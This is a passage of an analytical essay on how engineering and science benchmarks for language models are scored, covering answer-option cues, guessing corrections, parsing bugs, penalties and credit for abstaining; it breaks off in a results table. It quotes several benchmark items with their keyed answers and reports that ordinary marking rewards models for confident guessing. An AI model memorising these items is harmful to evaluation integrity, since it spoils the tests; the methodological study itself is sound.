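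The options contained cues as well. In over 55% of the questions the right answer was longer than every other option, compared with the 25% expected by chance. "Always" occurred 49 times, only in wrong options, while "may" occurred 13 times, only in right ones. A test-taker who knew no geology could have used these patterns to score well above chance. The instructions to GPT-5.2 may have contributed to the length pattern, because they asked for options of similar length but the right answer was the longest in two of their three sample questions.

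Ermilov lengthened 136 distractors, which cut the share of questions where the right answer was the single longest option to 43.2%. He added "may" to 13 wrong options so that the word no longer pointed to the right answer. He also replaced "always" with words such as "invariably" and "necessarily", but these still occur only in wrong options. A model could therefore still benefit from avoiding options with absolute words, though Ermilov estimates that this would help on fewer than 10% of the questions.

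He points out that always choosing the longest option would fail more often than it succeeds, but it would still score at least 43%, against 25% for random guessing. He also argues that the remaining cues affect all models equally and so shouldn't distort comparisons between them. This is less convincing, because a cue helps a weak model more than one that would answer correctly without it. The right answer is the longest option in 55.6% of the hard questions but only 40.5% of the medium ones, which may partly explain why models did worse on the medium questions.

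### Why the same model gets 99.8% on one bank and 62.3% on the other

Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 504 of the 505 FormationEval questions, but 187 of the 300 multiple-choice questions on PetroBench. Other developers' models show similar gaps. Where the two benchmarks tested different versions of a model, PetroBench used the newer one.

| Developer | FormationEval | PetroBench multiple choice |
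|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro, 99.8% | Gemini 3 Pro, 62.3% |
| DeepSeek | V3.2, 94.9% | V3.2 Thinking, 44.7% |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2 Thinking, 97.2% | Kimi K2.5, 65.3% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5, 97.0% | Claude Opus 4.6, 54.7% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.2, 97.4% | GPT-5.4, 41.7% |
| xAI | Grok 4.1 Fast, 97.6% | Grok 4.2, 28.0% |

Llama 3.2 3B, a model small enough to run on a phone, had the lowest score on FormationEval, 57.6%. Six of the eight models tested on PetroBench scored below that, though all are far more capable.

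The mix of branches does not appear to explain the gap between FormationEval and PetroBench scores. Gemini 3 Pro got every FormationEval question on drilling, production and reservoir engineering right, but it scored 56, 66 and 66 out of 100 in these branches on PetroBench, so no weighting of the three could raise its average there above 66%. Even with only 24 drilling questions in FormationEval, a perfect score implies a true accuracy of at least about 86% on such questions. More than half of FormationEval is petrophysics, the study of rock properties through measurements such as well logs, but this was its hardest subject and so can't account for the higher scores. The branch scores call for some caution, though, because GPT-5.4's add up to 141 while Wang and colleagues give its total as 125.

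The published scores also rule out the length cue as the main cause. Gemini 3 Pro missed at most one of the about 287 FormationEval questions whose right answer is not the longest option, so it scored over 99% on them.

Wrong keys in PetroBench could explain part of the gap, but probably not much of it. Gemini 3 Pro chose a different answer from the key on 113 of the 300 questions. For wrong keys to account for all of these, nearly 38% of the keys would have to be wrong, almost six times the estimated error rate in MMLU, even though specialists had reviewed the questions that several models missed. Counting how often most of the eight models chose the same option and the key was a different one would test this, but the paper gives only totals, not the models' answers to individual questions. Ermilov has published every model's answer to every question. The near-perfect agreement between Gemini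 3 Pro and his keys is reassuring, although models could share a mistake with GPT-5.2, which wrote the keys.

Settings can greatly change an individual model's score. Berriche and colleagues describe a cybersecurity benchmark whose program cut off each reply at the first line break. Qwen3.6 put a line break in its reasoning before it reached an answer, so its replies came out empty. Fixing this raised its score by 85.9 points. Something similar could have happened to Grok 4.2, which got 11 of PetroBench's 100 drilling questions right, well below chance, though Wang and colleagues attribute its low score to overthinking the distractors.

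Response times also give some evidence about settings. On PetroBench, the models rank in almost the same order by average time per multiple-choice question as by accuracy. Kimi K2.5 and Gemini 3 Pro took 41 and 35 seconds and came first and second, while GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.2 took 3 and 4 seconds and came last. The fast models might have done better with more time to reason, but a lack of reasoning is unlikely to explain Gemini 3 Pro's 62.3%. Running both banks through the same program would show how much the settings matter.

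The effect of language is harder to judge. FormationEval is in English, while PetroBench is probably mostly in Chinese, since building it involved standardizing mixed Chinese and English text. The four Chinese models averaged 50.3% on PetroBench's multiple-choice questions and the four others averaged 46.7%, but without Grok 4.2 the remaining three would average 52.9%. These results give little sign that Chinese developers' models had an advantage. All eight models could still have done worse in Chinese than they would have in English, and running them on a translated version of the bank would test this.

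That leaves the questions themselves as the most likely main cause. Ermilov told GPT-5.2 to write questions that each tested one concept and that an expert could answer without the book. University and qualification exams, which supplied much of PetroBench, can test any detail on the syllabus, including the exact parameters and rules that Wang and colleagues blame for the low drilling scores. The two banks also differ in who wrote the questions, so comparing their scores can't separate the effect of the author from that of the material. One way to separate them would be to have GPT-5.2 write questions from drilling standards using Ermilov's procedure. If Gemini 3 Pro still scored close to 100%, the author would matter more than the material, but if its score fell towards 60%, the exact details in the standards would be the better explanation.

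## Why do scores fall when the answer options are taken away?

EPRI's electric-power test isolates the effect of format better than the petroleum banks do, because the same models answered questions from a single bank both with and without answer options.

### EPRI's three phases

In phase 1, the models answered multiple-choice questions from memory, and in phase 2 they answered the same questions with access to web search. For phase 3, EPRI rewrote questions so that the models had to answer in their own words, again with web search. EPRI's slides give difficulty-weighted scores for four models, using the median of three runs.

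| Model | Multiple choice | Multiple choice, web search | Open-ended, web search | Drop without options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 88% | 88% | 52% | 36 points |
| GPT-5 | 87% | 88% | 67% | 21 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87% | 88% | 64% | 24 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84% | 88% | 63% | 25 points |

The drops average 26.5 points, which rounds to the 27 that EPRI (2025) announced in a press release. If they were measured from phase 1, the average would be 25, so EPRI evidently compared the two phases that allowed web search. That comparison is better because the models had the same tools in both phases. EPRI also tested a fifth model, Perplexity's Sonar Pro, which Behr (2025) ranks just ahead of Grok 4 in *Advanced AI fails test on grid knowledge*. If the published average includes Sonar Pro, its drop must have been between about 27 and 31 points.

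With options and web search, all four models scored 88%, so phase 2 would not help a utility choose between them. Wrong answer keys may have capped all four at about the same level. Without options, their scores were spread over 15 points.

EPRI's specialists based the questions on public documents, and in phase 3 the models could search for them. The models still lost 21 to 36 points without the answer options, so gaps in what they had memorized are unlikely to be the whole explanation. Search also helped little on multiple choice, adding nothing for Grok 4, one point each for GPT-5 and Gemini, and four for Claude.

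The drop doesn't seem to be confined to the hardest questions. Behr reports that GPT-5 got 63% of the hardest open-ended questions right and the other models between 46% and 59%. EPRI's press release gives a wider range, 46% to 71%, without a breakdown by model. If the three difficulty levels have equal numbers of questions, the hardest ones count for half of the total score. A model with 67% overall and 63% on the hardest questions must then have averaged about 71% on the questions EPRI aims at early-career and experienced engineers, which is still far below 88%.

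### How solid the 27 points are

EPRI's public summaries include few details about how it marked the short answers. EPRI Journal (2026) describes automated scoring with Inspect, an open-source testing framework from the UK AI Security Institute, with optional expert review for high-stakes questions and edge cases. Inspect can compare text or have a language model grade an answer, so the choice of software doesn't show how strictly the answers were marked. The stricter the marking, the larger the measured gap between multiple-choice and short-answer scores.

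The two scores may also cover different questions. According to the press release, EPRI asked "the same questions" in open-ended form, but EPRI Journal describes phase 3 as using a reformulated subset. Both could be true if EPRI recalculated the multiple-choice scores for that subset. The slides contain no sign of this, so the 88% probably comes from the whole bank and the lower scores from part of it.

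If the rewritten questions were harder than the full set, that could explain some of the drop, but probably not much. Suppose a model gets 95% of easy multiple-choice questions right, 90% of medium ones and 84% of hard ones. With equal numbers at each level, its weighted score is 88%. Even if EPRI had rewritten only hard questions, the multiple-choice score on them would be 84%, which accounts for four points of the drop. The subset could differ in other ways, for instance if EPRI picked the questions that were easiest to rewrite. EPRI could resolve this by publishing the multiple-choice score on the rewritten questions alone.

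The four models are also out of date. GPT-5 scores 150 on the capability index of the research group Epoch AI, while Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, scores 161. EPRI now adds newer models to a public website, *The Power Sector’s AI Benchmarking Hub*, where it still finds that models generally do better on multiple choice than on short answers and that web search helps only slightly. I expect the gap to narrow as models improve, because they have little room left above 88% on multiple choice and a lot of room on open-ended questions. But any part of the gap caused by badly worded questions or overly strict marking would remain.

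EPRI's *Benchmarking AI for the Power Sector* (2025) concludes that multiple-choice scores overstate models' real-world performance. Raphael, EPRI's chief AI officer, writes that these scores benefit from the format and don't necessarily show proficiency. That is probably right, but open-ended scores can also be too low. How much each error contributes to the drop depends on how the answer options help a model.

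### What a model can do with options

Suppose a question asks for the pressure range of the low-pressure blowout preventer test. Without options, a model has to produce "250 to 350 psi" itself. If the options are 20 to 30, 250 to 350, 2,000 to 3,000 and 10,000 to 15,000 psi, it only has to recognize the right range as more familiar than the others. It can also rule out 10,000 to 15,000 psi as too high for a low-pressure test and choose among the other three. If 200 to 300 psi were also an option, neither method would help much, so the size of the advantage depends on the distractors.

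In calculation questions, a model can work backwards from the answer options. The pressure of a column of drilling fluid, in psi, is 0.052 times its density in pounds per gallon times its depth in feet. If a question asks what density balances 5,200 psi at 10,000 feet, a model can put each option into the formula and keep the one that gives 5,200, which is 10 pounds per gallon. A model can also choose the right option despite a small error. If it wrongly calculates 10.4, it will still choose 10 when the alternatives are 9, 11 and 12. In an open-ended version, 10.4 would fail under the rule that Chandak and colleagues use, which accepts numbers only within 1%.

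Options also let a model catch mistakes by checking whether its answer is listed, which it can't do on an open-ended question. Chandak and colleagues found that models typically start on a multiple-choice question as if it had no options, then try again or go through the options one by one if their answer isn't there. Partly for this reason, every model they tested wrote longer replies to multiple-choice questions than to the same questions without options.

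One of their examples, a thermodynamics question from MMLU-Pro (a harder, ten-option successor to MMLU), shows several of these effects together. It asks for the total change in entropy when 14 grams of nitrogen doubles its volume in a reversible expansion at constant temperature. The entropy of the gas rises by

$$\Delta S = nR\ln 2 = 0.5 \times 8.314 \times 0.693 \approx 2.88\ \text{J/K}$$

where $n$ is the amount of gas in moles and $R$ is the gas constant. The surroundings lose the same amount, so the total change is zero, and zero is the answer in the key. Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google, answered 2.89 J/K when it had no options. With options, it calculated 2.88, saw that this wasn't listed and chose the nearest value, 3.2. A more careful model could have taken the missing 2.88 as a hint that "total" includes the surroundings. A test-taker who knew no thermodynamics could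 also have got the question right, because zero is the only option without a unit.

Without the options, the word "total" is the only sign that the surroundings count. Many engineers would probably read the question as Gemma did. Options often show what sort of answer is expected. "At what pressure must a crew test a blowout preventer?" has one answer for the low-pressure test and another for the high-pressure test, and the rules differ between countries. Four options between 200 and 500 psi make it clear that the question is about the low-pressure test and that the answer should be a range in psi.

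### Choosing is easier than judging

A model can choose the right option by finding it more plausible than the others, without knowing that it is right, because the format guarantees that one option is correct. Chandak and colleagues tested how much this matters by showing models the options one at a time and asking whether each was correct. A model got credit only if it accepted the right option and rejected all the others.

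On the hardest problems in MATH, a set of competition mathematics questions, Qwen2.5-7B scored about 50% when it judged single options and about 52% when it had to produce the answer itself. Its ordinary multiple-choice score was much higher. On MMLU-Pro, scores for judging single options were also close to open-ended scores, and even the largest model in that comparison, with 32 billion parameters, reached only about 60% on open-ended questions. Much of the advantage of multiple choice therefore seems to come from seeing the options side by side.

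The one-at-a-time rule is strict, though. A model that judged each of ten options correctly 95% of the time, with independent errors, would get all ten right, and so earn credit, on only about 60% of questions. The two scores could therefore be close partly by coincidence.

### Finding the answer without the question

Sometimes the options alone give away the answer. To measure this, Chandak and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the right option without seeing the question. They used options from each benchmark's training questions where these existed, and otherwise from half of the test questions, then tested the model on options from questions not used in training. The last column of the table uses the earlier formula for blind guessing to give the share of answers a test-taker would have to know, guessing on the rest, to match the model's score.

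| Benchmark | Chance level | Score from the options alone | Equivalent share known |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25% | 39% | 19% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% | 34% |
| SuperGPQA | 10% | 34% | 27% |
| TruthfulQA v2 | 50% | 83% | 66% |

MMLU's questions come from exams that people wrote, and it has the weakest cues of the four. MMLU-Pro went from four options to ten by adding distractors written by GPT-4 Turbo. This should have made guessing harder, but it also gave the classifier a new cue, the difference between the original options and the added ones. A guesser who could tell them apart would have a 25% chance of being right instead of 10%. If the remaining four options also had cues as strong as MMLU's, the score would come close to the 41% that the classifier reached. This is only a rough account, because not all of MMLU-Pro comes from MMLU.

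Such cues are hard to remove. GoldenSwag, a cleaned-up subset of the commonsense reasoning test HellaSwag, keeps questions that models found harder to answer from the options alone. The trained classifier nevertheless scored 93% on GoldenSwag, against 87% on HellaSwag. The cleaning had removed the patterns that a model uses without training but left others. Ermilov's repairs to FormationEval could have the same weakness, because he looked for cues he could name, such as length and absolute words.

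These results show that the options contain information, but not that models use it. Qwen3-4B scored 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone without the special training, compared with 41% with it. A model that can also see the question may not need the cues. So subtracting 41 points, or even 31, from a model's MMLU-Pro score would be wrong.

If cues are as strong in EPRI's questions as in MMLU, they and lucky guesses could account for roughly 13 of the 21 points GPT-5 lost. Suppose that GPT-5 knew the answers to 67% of the questions, that each had four options, and that on the other 33% it did as well as the classifier did on MMLU. It would then get 39% of those right and score about 80% overall, compared with its actual score of 88%. Partial knowledge, which lets a model eliminate some options, could account for the rest, and so could open-ended questions on which GPT-5 knew the answer but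 was marked wrong. EPRI reports no options-only test in its public summaries. Running one would be easy and would replace the 39% borrowed from MMLU with a measured figure.

### Questions that need their options

Chandak and colleagues couldn't simply delete the options from MMLU-Pro, because some questions, such as "Which of the following options is correct?", can't be answered without them. Others have several right answers, only one of which is listed, or don't specify how detailed the answer should be.

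They had DeepSeek-V3 rate how well each of the 12,000 questions could stand alone, on a scale from 1 to 10, and kept the 5,500 that scored at least 8. They drew 800 of these, balanced across subjects, and two of the researchers checked each one. Both had to agree that the question was specific enough and had a single correct answer, and 493 passed. If the same share of all 5,500 would pass, only about 3,400 of the original 12,000 questions, or 28%, work without their options.

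GPQA-Diamond, the most carefully checked part of GPQA, had a higher pass rate (126 of 198 questions). The researchers weren't specialists in every subject, so they will have misjudged some questions in both sets.

The filtering also made questions on law, psychology and history much rarer, while mathematics, physics, chemistry and engineering kept more of theirs, because a numerical answer is usually unique. In an engineering bank, a question about the density of drilling fluid would survive, but questions about rules and procedures are more like law questions and so may be removed more often.

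Without answer options, a good answer can be marked wrong, as an MMLU-Pro biology question shows. The question is which components of eukaryotic cells (such as those of animals and plants) are missing from bacteria. The reference answer lists six: the nuclear membrane, histones, the mitotic spindle, Golgi apparatus, mitochondria and endoplasmic reticulum. It is by far the longest option, so a test-taker could choose it for that reason alone. Two of the other options, one of them "Centrioles, lysosomes, microtubules", also list things that bacteria generally lack, so the reference is just the most complete answer. Without options, a student might write a good answer such as "a nucleus, mitochondria, Golgi apparatus and endoplasmic reticulum". But the matching model has instructions to accept only answers that cover everything in the reference, so it should reject this one for leaving out histones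 and the spindle.

Vague stems don't fully explain the lower scores, because scores also fell on questions with clear stems. When Chandak and colleagues removed the options from the 126 GPQA-Diamond questions that passed the check, scores fell by over 20% across models, and the best models reached only 60%. This is the strongest evidence that the options themselves make questions easier. However, the models were those of early 2025, and a score near 60% on 126 questions has a margin of error of almost nine points.

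EPRI rewrote its questions, which can fix a stem like "Which of the following...", but a rewritten question can still have several good answers. Suppose that GPT-5 could correctly answer 75% of the rewritten questions, and that a fifth of them were vague enough for the marker to reject half of its correct answers. Its score would be

$$0.8 \times 75\% + 0.2 \times 0.5 \times 75\% = 67.5\%$$

which is almost exactly what EPRI reported. In that case about 13 points of GPT-5's drop would come from losing the options and 8 from the questions. Nothing EPRI has published in its summaries rules this out, or rules out that all the stems were clear. Power engineers who hadn't written the questions could take the open-ended version themselves. If they too lost many points to the marker, the questions would be at fault.

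Chandak and colleagues compared 17 models with and without answer options, and the rankings changed even after they filtered out vague questions. Without options, Gemma 3 27B and a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs fell considerably in the MMLU-Pro rankings, and Llama 4 Scout and WizardLM 2 fell in the GPQA-Diamond rankings. Small commercial models such as GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku rose, which Chandak and colleagues suggest is because developers tune commercial models for conversation, where users don't supply options. When the researchers put the vague questions back into MMLU-Pro, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-32B also dropped considerably, so vague questions can affect some models more than others.

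In EPRI's table, Grok 4 lost 36 points when the options were removed, while GPT-5 lost 21. Grok 4 may have relied more on the options or searched the web less well. It may also have given single, brief answers to vague questions where GPT-5 covered several interpretations, and a marker that ignores extra material would favor GPT-5's answers. Checking which explanation is right would require reading the models' answers.

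## How much of an objective score is guessing or formatting?

A model earns some of its points on objective questions by guessing, and it can lose others when the scoring program misreads its answers. NuclearQAv2, the Los Alamos benchmark for nuclear engineering, shows both effects. It has 750 true/false or yes/no questions, 206 numeric questions and 283 verbal questions with answers of a few words. Yuchi and colleagues published their scoring code with the results.

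### Correcting for guessing

The earlier formula for blind guessing gives an expected score of $p = k + (1-k)c$, where $k$ is the share of answers a model knows and $c$ is the chance level. Solving for $k$ gives the correction for guessing:

$$k = \frac{p-c}{1-c}$$

On a true/false test, where $c$ is 0.5, a score of 80% becomes 60%. With four options it becomes 73%.

According to *Scoring Single-Response Multiple-Choice Items* (Kanzow, Schmidt and Kanzow, 2023), examiners have corrected scores for guessing since the 1920s with the formula $R - W/(n-1)$, where $R$ is the number of right answers, $W$ the number of wrong ones and $n$ the number of options. On a four-option test, blind guessing produces on average three wrong answers for every right one, so the formula subtracts one point for every three wrong answers. If the number of options varies, the correction has to be made for each question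 separately, as in *MuseBench* (2026), a test of how well models understand audiovisual art.

The formula assumes that a test-taker either knows the answer or guesses blindly, so it fails when the test-taker has partial knowledge. Suppose a model can rule out two of the four options on every question and picks one of the other two at random. It scores 50%, which the formula converts to 33% of answers known, although the model doesn't know any answer for certain.

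Misconceptions cause the opposite error. A model that knows 80% of the answers on a true/false test and is firmly wrong about the other 20% never guesses, but the formula still cuts its score to 60%. We can't tell from the score alone whether a model's wrong answers come from guesses or misconceptions, so a corrected score is only a rough estimate.

The correction for guessing can't change the ranking of models that answer every question on the same test, because it rescales all their scores in the same way. Pink, Meisel and colleagues (2026) simulated exams in *Effects of Test Length and Scoring Methods on Pass or Fail Classification* and found that penalties for wrong answers changed no pass or fail decisions once they adjusted the pass mark to match. The correction is useful for comparing formats with different chance levels, such as true/false and short-answer questions.

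### NuclearQAv2 after the correction

| Model | True/false | True/false, corrected | Numeric | Verbal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 80.2% | 60.4% | 66.5% | 82.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 79.9% | 59.8% | 72.3% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 79.6% | 59.2% | 79.1% | 78.3% |
| Nemotron-3 Super | 79.2% | 58.5% | 74.1% | 79.3% |
| Llama 3 70B | 76.0% | 52.0% | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| GPT-4o | 73.1% | 46.1% | 67.0% | 74.8% |
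| Llama 3 8B | 71.7% | 43.5% | 47.1% | 48.7% |
| Nova Pro | 57.0% | 14.0% | 58.4% | 70.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 38.3% | −23.4% | 3.1% | 51.6% |

Before the correction, only three of the nine models, gpt-oss-120B and the two Llamas, do best on true/false questions. After it, true/false is the lowest of the three scores for every model. Yuchi and colleagues nevertheless conclude that most models do best on true/false questions, and attribute this to the relative ease of recognizing facts. GPT-5.2's corrected true/false score of 60.4% has a margin of error of about 6 points, so it is clearly below the model's 82.3% on verbal questions. The other three leading models have similar gaps of 19 to 21 points. For every model except gpt-oss-120B, the corrected true/false score is closer to the numeric score than to the verbal one, and for GPT-5.2 and the two Llamas the gap to the numeric score could be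 due to chance.

None of this shows that the true/false questions are the hardest. If GPT-5.2's wrong answers all came from misconceptions, its 80.2% would need no correction for guessing. Its verbal score also depends on the model that marked the answers, which in the published code is GPT-J 6B, a small model from 2021. But over a quarter of the answers marked correct would have to be wrong to bring the verbal score down to the corrected 60.4%.

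The chance level is also uncertain, because Yuchi and colleagues don't report how many of the 750 answers are "true" or "yes". If 70% were, a model that always answered "true" or "yes" would score 70%, and GPT-5.2's 80.2% would be only 34% of the way from there to a perfect score. An imbalance is quite possible, because Llama 3 70B wrote some of these questions from a textbook, and a model given a passage may restate a fact more easily than falsify one. Llama 3 8B is only 1.3 points behind GPT-4o on true/false questions but 26 points behind on verbal ones, as one would expect if the true/false questions had an easy pattern.

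True/false questions make up 61% of the bank, so they have the most weight in the total scores. Nova Pro beat Llama 3 8B by 11 points on numeric questions and 22 on verbal ones, but its total score was lower, at 60.4% against 62.4%.

### Scores below chance

Lack of knowledge alone can't explain Mistral 7B's score of 38.3%. Answering 750 questions by coin toss would give a score between 46% and 54% about 95% of the time, far above Mistral's. If every reply had been readable, reversing all of Mistral's answers would have given a score of 61.7%.

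One possible cause is that the program couldn't read many of the replies. The prompt asks for a single answer in a LaTeX box (a typesetting command that frames text) with no explanation. The program removes the box and compares the rest with the key. If the key is "False", a bare "False" counts as correct, but "The answer is False" without a box counts as wrong. The paper describes treating "yes" and "true" as the same answer, but the published settings don't include this step, so "Yes" may also have counted as wrong where the key had "True".

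Mistral's other scores also suggest a formatting problem. On verbal questions, which a language model marked, it did slightly better than Llama 3 8B, a model of similar size. On numeric questions, which a program marked, it got about 6 of 206 right, while Llama got 97. If Mistral was as accurate as Llama on its readable true/false replies, about 47% of its true/false replies must have been unreadable.

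The numeric settings also have faults. They stop a reply at the first full stop or line break, so 3.7 would become 3 and be marked wrong for being 19% too low. A reply that begins with a line break would come out empty, and "200 kg" would fail because of the unit. These faults can't have spoiled most of the stronger models' answers, since gpt-oss-120B scored 79%. Perhaps most of the expected answers are whole numbers, or the stopping rule didn't apply to every model.

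Requiring an exact match can hide nearly all of what a model knows. Berriche and colleagues describe a cybersecurity benchmark on which the same replies from a model called Primus-Merged scored 0.3% when they had to match the answer exactly and 80.0% when they only had to begin with it.

The other likely cause is a bias towards one answer. If 62% of the answers were "true" or "yes", a model that always said "false" or "no" would score 38%, almost exactly Mistral's score. Researchers could tell the two causes apart by reading the replies. If the program misread them, many would contain neither label in the expected form, and accuracy on the rest would be at or above 50%. If Mistral had a bias, the replies would be readable, but it would get nearly all the "false" items right and nearly all the "true" ones wrong. Mistral could also hold false beliefs about most of the questions, but that is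 hard to reconcile with its 52% on verbal questions. Researchers could test this by asking about the negation of each statement, because a model with a consistent false belief would change its answer and a model that always says "false" would not. The same checks would help explain Grok 4.2's 11% on PetroBench's drilling questions.

### Four models at 80%

GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4, gpt-oss-120B and Nemotron-3 Super all scored between 79.2% and 80.2% on true/false questions, although their scores on numeric questions span 13 points. Such a ceiling could occur if 20% of the true/false answer keys were wrong.

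If wrong answer keys explained every miss at a score of 80%, about 150 of the 750 keys would be wrong, roughly three times the 6.49% error rate estimated for MMLU. That seems high, because people wrote some of the questions and checked the generated ones for ambiguity. With an error rate of 6.5%, a score of 80% would correspond to a true accuracy of about 85%, so the models would still be getting about 15% of the questions wrong.

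The number of questions that all four models missed would be good evidence of whether wrong answer keys caused the mistakes. If each model's mistakes were random, all four would miss only about one of the same questions in the whole bank. If wrong keys caused every mistake, all four would miss the same 150 or so questions. The actual number is probably in between, because some questions are hard for every model.

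Nuclear engineers would then have to check the questions that the models missed in common against the textbook. Agreement among strong models is weaker evidence of an error in the answer key on a true/false question than on a four-option question, because models that miss a true/false question have only one wrong answer to give. Running a much stronger model would be a cheaper test. A score well above 80% would show that the ceiling theory is wrong, while another score of about 80% would make it more plausible.

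### No reasoning, and a wide tolerance

The prompts for true/false and numeric questions also tell models not to explain their answers. A language model writes its reply piece by piece and can use the intermediate results it has already written down. Without those steps, it has to produce the final result directly.

The question about natural uranium for enriched fuel shows how much work that can involve. Enrichment splits natural uranium into fuel with more uranium-235 and leftovers with less. If $x_p$, $x_f$ and $x_t$ are the shares of uranium-235 in the fuel, the natural uranium and the leftovers, the amount of natural uranium needed per kilogram of uranium-235 in the fuel is

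$$F = \frac{x_p - x_t}{x_p\,(x_f - x_t)}$$

If the fuel is 3% uranium-235, natural uranium is 0.711% and the leftover uranium is 0.25%, $F$ is 199 kg, close to the expected answer of 200. A model that isn't allowed to write out its working has to recall the formula, choose the missing values and do the arithmetic all at once, or remember the result.

Some models reason in a separate, hidden stage before they reply, so the instruction may not affect them all equally. This could explain why OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120B beat the company's GPT-5.2 by 13 points on numeric questions. Yuchi and colleagues don't report the reasoning settings, but GPT-5.4 took only about 3 seconds per multiple-choice question on PetroBench, which suggests that it often runs with little reasoning by default. Rerunning the questions with reasoning allowed would show how much of the numeric shortfall comes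 from the instruction.

The uranium question doesn't specify the fuel's enrichment or how much uranium-235 stays in the leftovers. If the fuel is enriched to between 3% and 5% and the leftovers contain between 0.2% and 0.3%, the answer ranges from 183 to 229 kg. That whole range is within 15% of the expected answer, so here the tolerance keeps models from losing marks because the question is underspecified.

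A 15% tolerance on numeric answers also lets some rough guesses count as correct. If a model knows only that an answer is between 100 and 1,000 and picks a number at random on a logarithmic scale, it has about a 13% chance of landing within 15% of the answer. If it can narrow the range to a factor of two, the chance rises to about 44%. Under the 1% tolerance that Chandak and colleagues use, those chances would be about 1% and 3%. A numeric score can therefore include some guessing, although much less than a true/false score.

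### Questions with several right answers

Allowing more than one right answer lowers the chance of guessing correctly. A select-all-that-apply question with four options has 15 possible combinations, so a random choice is right 6.7% of the time, compared with 25% on a single-answer question. With five options there are 31 combinations, and the chance falls to 3.2%. Guessing is easier if the question reveals how many options are right. If two of four are right, there are only six possible combinations, so a random choice is right 16.7% of the time.

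*SATA-BENCH* (Xu, Cui and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 1,604 select-all questions in areas such as law and biomedicine. Under exact matching, which gives a point only if a model ticks every right option and no wrong one, OpenAI's o3 had the best score, 41.8%, although 87.5% of the options it ticked were right. Nearly all the models tended to tick too few options. Llama 3.1 70B ticked on average 1.1 fewer than it should have, and got 17.9% of the questions entirely right.

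Telling three of the models how many options were right raised their average score from 33% to 54%. Blind guessing can't explain the gain, because a typical question had about ten options and three right answers, which makes 120 possible combinations. The original scores evidently understated the models' knowledge because the models were bad at judging how many options to select. Xu and colleagues suspect that this weakness comes from training and testing on questions with a single right answer.

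Exact matching gives zero both to a model that misses one of three right options and to one that ticks only wrong options. *SPM-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for scanning probe microscopy, raises the same objection. Partial credit separates the two models but brings back a floor, a score that a model can get without reading the question. One common measure, the Jaccard index, divides the number of right options ticked by the number of options that are either right or ticked. If three out of five options are right, a model that ticks two of those three and nothing else gets 67%, but a model that ticks all five gets 60%. A bank that mixes single-answer and select-all questions should therefore report the two scores separately, with the floor for each.

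### Penalties and credit for "I don't know"

Under ordinary marking, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this encourages models to state falsehoods confidently. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". NuclearQAv2's true/false questions don't either, because the marking program accepts only an answer that matches the key.

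Penalties change the calculation. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points. A model that is right with probability $p$ then expects

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is positive only if $p$ is greater than $t$. A penalty of 1 point makes answering worthwhile above 50% confidence, 3 points above 75%, and 9 points above 90%. The old correction $R - W/(n-1)$ is the special case in which $t$ equals the chance level. It makes a blind guess worth nothing on average, but anyone with even slight partial knowledge still gains by guessing.

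The size of the penalty for wrong answers can greatly change GPT-5.2's true/false score. Suppose it knows 60% of the answers and guesses the other 40%, getting half of those right, so that 80% of its answers are right and 20% are wrong. It would score 80% with no penalty, 60% with a penalty of 1 point per wrong answer, 20% with 3 points and −100% with 9 points. If it answered "I don't know" instead of guessing, it would score 60% under all four schemes.

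For an engineer who needs the pressure range for a blowout preventer test, "I don't know" is better than an outdated range, so a high penalty for wrong answers is reasonable. India's GATE, an entrance exam for engineering graduates, deducts marks for wrong answers. Kanzow and colleagues, however, recommend plain right-or-wrong marking for students, partly because penalties make scores depend on willingness to take risks as well.

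Models also differ in how often they abstain. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026), which compared marking schemes on 31 models, found that GPT models rarely abstained, while Cohere's Command-R+ often did. Penalties for wrong answers barely changed the ranking, however. This is expected where models seldom abstain, because a penalty then only rescales their scores.

Elimination scoring changed the ranking more than rewording the prompt did. Under this scheme, a model lists the options it believes are wrong. It gets credit for each distractor it lists, but nothing if it lists the right answer. This measures the partial knowledge that the correction for guessing ignores. On the blowout preventer question, a model that rejected the two implausibly high ranges but couldn't decide between the current range and the outdated one would get two-thirds of a point.

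Combined measures don't necessarily discourage guessing either. OpenAI's SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, comes with an F-score that combines the share of all questions a model gets right with the share of its attempted answers that are right. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), which introduced SimpleQA, acknowledges that this rewards guessing whenever a model is more than 50% sure. The threshold is in fact lower, because a guess raises the expected F-score whenever its chance of being right is more than half the model's current F-score. A model with an F-score of 60% gains by guessing whenever it has more than a 30% chance of being right.

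In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) propose stating the marking scheme in the question, so that a model can decide when to risk an answer. They had four leading models answer each SimpleQA question twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. This reduced errors but also lowered accuracy for all four, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. Giving partial credit for abstaining, and saying so in the question, rewards this caution.

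It is less clear how well models can follow such instructions. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) reports that an earlier attempt to train models to adjust to different stated thresholds failed to produce distinct behavior for each one, and proposes a new training method. Until models can adjust reliably, a test with stated penalties will partly measure how well they follow the marking scheme.

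## Why can models score higher on written answers than on multiple choice?

The eight models that Wang and colleagues tested on PetroBench averaged 77.6% of full marks on short written answers and 48.5% on multiple choice. That gap is about as large as EPRI's but in the opposite direction, since EPRI's models lost about 27 points when they had to write their own answers. The marking alone could produce much of PetroBench's gap, because its written score averages marks for accuracy, conciseness and other qualities, whereas EPRI's written score measures only accuracy.

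### The results

The table lists the models by multiple-choice score. The corrected columns use the formula for blind guessing, with an assumed four options per question because the paper doesn't give the number.

| Model | Short answer (out of 10) | Term definition (out of 10) | Multiple choice | Corrected | True/false | Corrected |
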